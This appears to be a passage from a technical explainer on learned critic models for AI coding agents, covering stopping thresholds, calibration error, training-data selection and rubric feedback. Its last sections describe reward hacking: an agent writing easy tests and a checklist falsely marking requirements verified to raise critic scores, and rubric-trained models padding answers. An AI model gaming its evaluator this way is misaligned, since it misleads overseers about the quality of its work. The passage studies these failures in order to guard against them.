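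If scores are accurate probabilities, the trade-off can be calculated. Let $V$ be the value of a success, $c$ the cost of another attempt and $S$ the score that attempt will get. If the developer can return to the best earlier attempt, the threshold $t$ that gives the highest expected profit satisfies

$$V\,\mathbb{E}[\max(S - t,\,0)] = c.$$

Suppose scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely, a success is worth \$20 and an attempt costs \$2. The threshold is then 0.5, because a new attempt has a one-in-three chance of improving on that score by 0.3, which is worth \$2 on average. If the cost falls to \$1, the threshold rises to 0.65 and only a score of 0.8 meets it. The formula assumes that scores are independent across attempts, so it overestimates the benefit of another attempt on hard tasks, where one low score tends to follow another.

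Repeated attempts also give the critic more chances to accept bad work. If the critic wrongly accepts 20% of failures and the agent can't solve a task, the chance of a false acceptance within eight attempts is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. The risk can be greater when the agent receives the critic's feedback, because the agent may find changes that raise the score without fixing the problem.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule that limits this risk even when the agent adapts to the feedback. The rule compares the latest scores with those of failed attempts at the same round in past runs to produce a number $E$ that averages at most 1 for failures. A failure therefore has at most a 1 in 80 chance of reaching $E = 80$. Accepting only attempts with $E \geq 80$ limits the chance of a false acceptance over eight rounds to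 at most 10%.

The simple version of this protection needs at least 79 past failures per round, because $E$ can't exceed the number of past failures at that round plus one. Hegazy and colleagues use labelled runs to find a less strict rule that still meets the limit. The guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the past ones, so developers would need to collect new data after changing the agent.

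A developer can also set two score thresholds, accepting work above the higher one, rejecting work below the lower one and sending the rest to a human reviewer. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses such a rule and also checks some of the accepted and rejected cases. Without those checks, an upper threshold that is too low could let bad work through unnoticed.

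### Why a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts attempts into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{success rate}_b - \text{average score}_b\right|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of attempts in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If 100 attempts score 0.7 and 50 succeed, that group has a gap of 0.2. On attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Max, Shum and colleagues measured this error as 0.283 for the SWE-Gym verifier and 0.047 for their own critic. Wang and colleagues do not report it for their critic.

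The mix of successes and failures in the training data is one cause of poor calibration. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8, calibration error rose from 0.121 to 0.541, while AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738. The critic still ranked attempts about as well as before, but its scores no longer matched the success rates.

The same problem arises when a critic moves to harder work. If only the success rate changes, the corrected odds are

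$$\text{new odds} = \text{odds from score} \times \frac{\text{odds of success in new work}}{\text{odds of success in training}}.$$

If 70% of the critic's training examples were successes, a score of 0.7 means only that an attempt looks average. On new work where 40% of attempts succeed, the same score means a 40% chance of success.

Success can also mean different things. The BCE-floor critic learned to predict both test results from SWE-Gym and whether every line of a segment would survive to the merge, so a user who reads "70%" as the chance that the code works is slightly misreading the score.

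A poorly calibrated critic can still be used to stop attempts early, because a threshold chosen on past outcomes already allows for scores that are too high or too low. Overlapping scores are a more serious problem. Shum and colleagues found that one of their critics often gave failures high scores and successes low ones, and no threshold can separate those failures from those successes.

### Choosing training data

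A critic can also select records for fine-tuning, in which an agent's model learns to imitate examples of good work. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested each resulting model on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training segments | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 |
| Chosen at random | 231 |
| Scored highest by the critic | 239 |
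| All lines survived to the merge | 252 |

The model trained on the critic's selection solved six more tasks than the base model, or 1.2 points, a difference that can easily arise by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that repeated runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of about 2.1 points, or 11 tasks, so two equally good models would differ by six tasks or more over half the time. By the same study's method, reliably detecting a true difference of 1.2 points would take about 25 runs of each model.

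The evidence for selecting by code survival is stronger but still falls short of the usual threshold for significance, since 19 extra tasks is about 1.8 standard errors. Fine-tuning adds more randomness, because a second model trained on the same segments might perform differently. These results are too uncertain to establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the critic's scores provide a useful training signal.

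The experiment also does not test whether rubric supervision helps, because it has no comparison set chosen by an outcome-only critic. A developer who already has 3,673 segments with full survival would use those first. The critic would be more useful for finding good examples among the segments without outcomes, so a better test would add its choices to the 3,673 and measure whether the model improves further.

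If selecting segments by survival does give better examples, one reason may be that every segment selected this way led to committed code. The critic selected from all segments, including those in which the agent only answered a question, which may teach little about fixing bugs. Limiting the critic to segments with code changes would test this explanation.

### Using the rubric outputs to diagnose failures

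According to OpenHands' *Critic*, a guide to the company's Agent Canvas interface, users see the critic's success score below the agent's message and can expand it to see likely problems and their probabilities. By default, the critic runs when the agent sends a message or finishes, not after every action.

If users have turned on automatic refinement, the software responds to a poor result by sending the agent a message with the score and the likely problems. The message includes instructions to check each requirement, list what works and what needs fixing, and complete the task. The sample message in OpenHands' user guide includes "missing error handling" as a problem, but this is not one of the 24 published features.

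During refinement, the agent continues from its earlier work and knows what the critic predicted, whereas each attempt in the early-stopping experiment started from scratch. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this improves the result.

The critic computes the probability of insufficient testing and the success score separately, so a high value for the first does not show that missing tests lowered the second. Insufficient testing may not have caused the agent's failure either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changed the instructions of four coding agents to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The agents changed their behaviour as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks, but the number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any agent, and none of the changes was statistically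 significant.

These results suggest that telling an agent to write more tests may take more time without fixing the problem. They don't show that testing is useless, since an agent can run a project's existing tests without writing new ones.

Checking many features also increases false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each of the 13 agent faults in 2% of good segments, and these errors were independent, it would send back 23% of good segments. Developers could test whether the diagnosis helps by randomly assigning agents to receive the named problems, a general request to review their work, or no message. If the first two groups did equally well, naming the problems would not help the agent, though it might still help a human reviewer.

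The critic's speed makes this kind of feedback practical. In a test on ten segments, the critic took an average of 1.1 seconds to return its rubric predictions, while o3 took 17 seconds to fill in the form. Scoring all 151,837 segments one at a time would take the critic about two days and o3 about thirty days. The difference matters less for a single attempt that has already taken the agent several minutes. The test measured only time, and o3, unlike the critic, gives written evidence for its marks.

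### Training an agent against the critic

Wang and colleagues propose using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning but do not test this. Unlike selection, which chooses among behaviours the agent already has, reinforcement learning changes the agent, so it can teach the agent to exploit the critic's mistakes.

An agent working on the word counter might learn to write twenty tests that avoid the awkward cases, run them all and end with a checklist that marks every requirement as verified. The critic's only input is this record, so its success score may rise and its prediction of insufficient testing may fall, while the tool still miscounts "well-known". If such records get 0.8 and plainer records of correct work get 0.6, training will make the misleading behaviour more common.

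Rubric labels could make this harder by training the critic to recognise poor testing from the details of the record. But they could make it easier if o3 labelled testing by how it looked, because the agent would then learn to make its testing look good.

Shum and colleagues did train a coding agent with a critic's score, in combination with test results. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the reward was

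$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the work passes the tests,}\\ s & \text{if it fails,}\\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish.}\end{cases}$$

Under the combined reward, a failed attempt gets at most 1 and a successful one at least 1, however the critic scores them. The critic therefore gives the agent more detailed feedback, but the agent can never earn more by fooling the critic than by passing the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Training on the critic's score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combined reward.

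The critic's calibration had a large effect on the agent's performance. On Terminal-Bench, a separate set of tasks, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated critic scored 15.0, while one trained with the better critic alone scored 31.3. In real use, there are often no tests to limit the damage from a bad critic.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in models that answer medical and science questions. One language model marked each answer against a rubric to supply the reward, and three stronger models checked its marks. When the marking model was weak, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. In medicine, all three stronger models at first rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met, and this share later rose to 65%. With a better marking model, the share stayed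 between 15% and 21%.

Problems remained in that medical run even with better marking. The stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so adding material was an easy way to score well.

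The coding rubric lists faults such as scope creep and unnecessary files, so it may discourage this kind of padding, but not the subtle bugs it leaves out.

Developers who train against a critic should therefore compare its scores with an independent check throughout training, such as hidden tests or human review of a sample. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a stronger judge every 20 training steps. A growing gap suggests that the agent is learning to raise its critic scores without a matching improvement in its work, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

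A team can adapt Mahmoud and colleagues' measure to a coding critic by having a reviewer check whether a fault has really gone when the critic stops predicting it after doing so earlier in training. If the critic stops predicting insufficient testing in 100 tasks, but reviewers still find it in 60 of them, most of the apparent improvement is false.

Developers can also track how agents achieve higher scores. Longer closing summaries, or more test files without more bugs caught, would be warning signs that agents are exploiting the critic. Wang and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the distribution of scores, but this can't distinguish real improvement from exploitation, because both raise the average.
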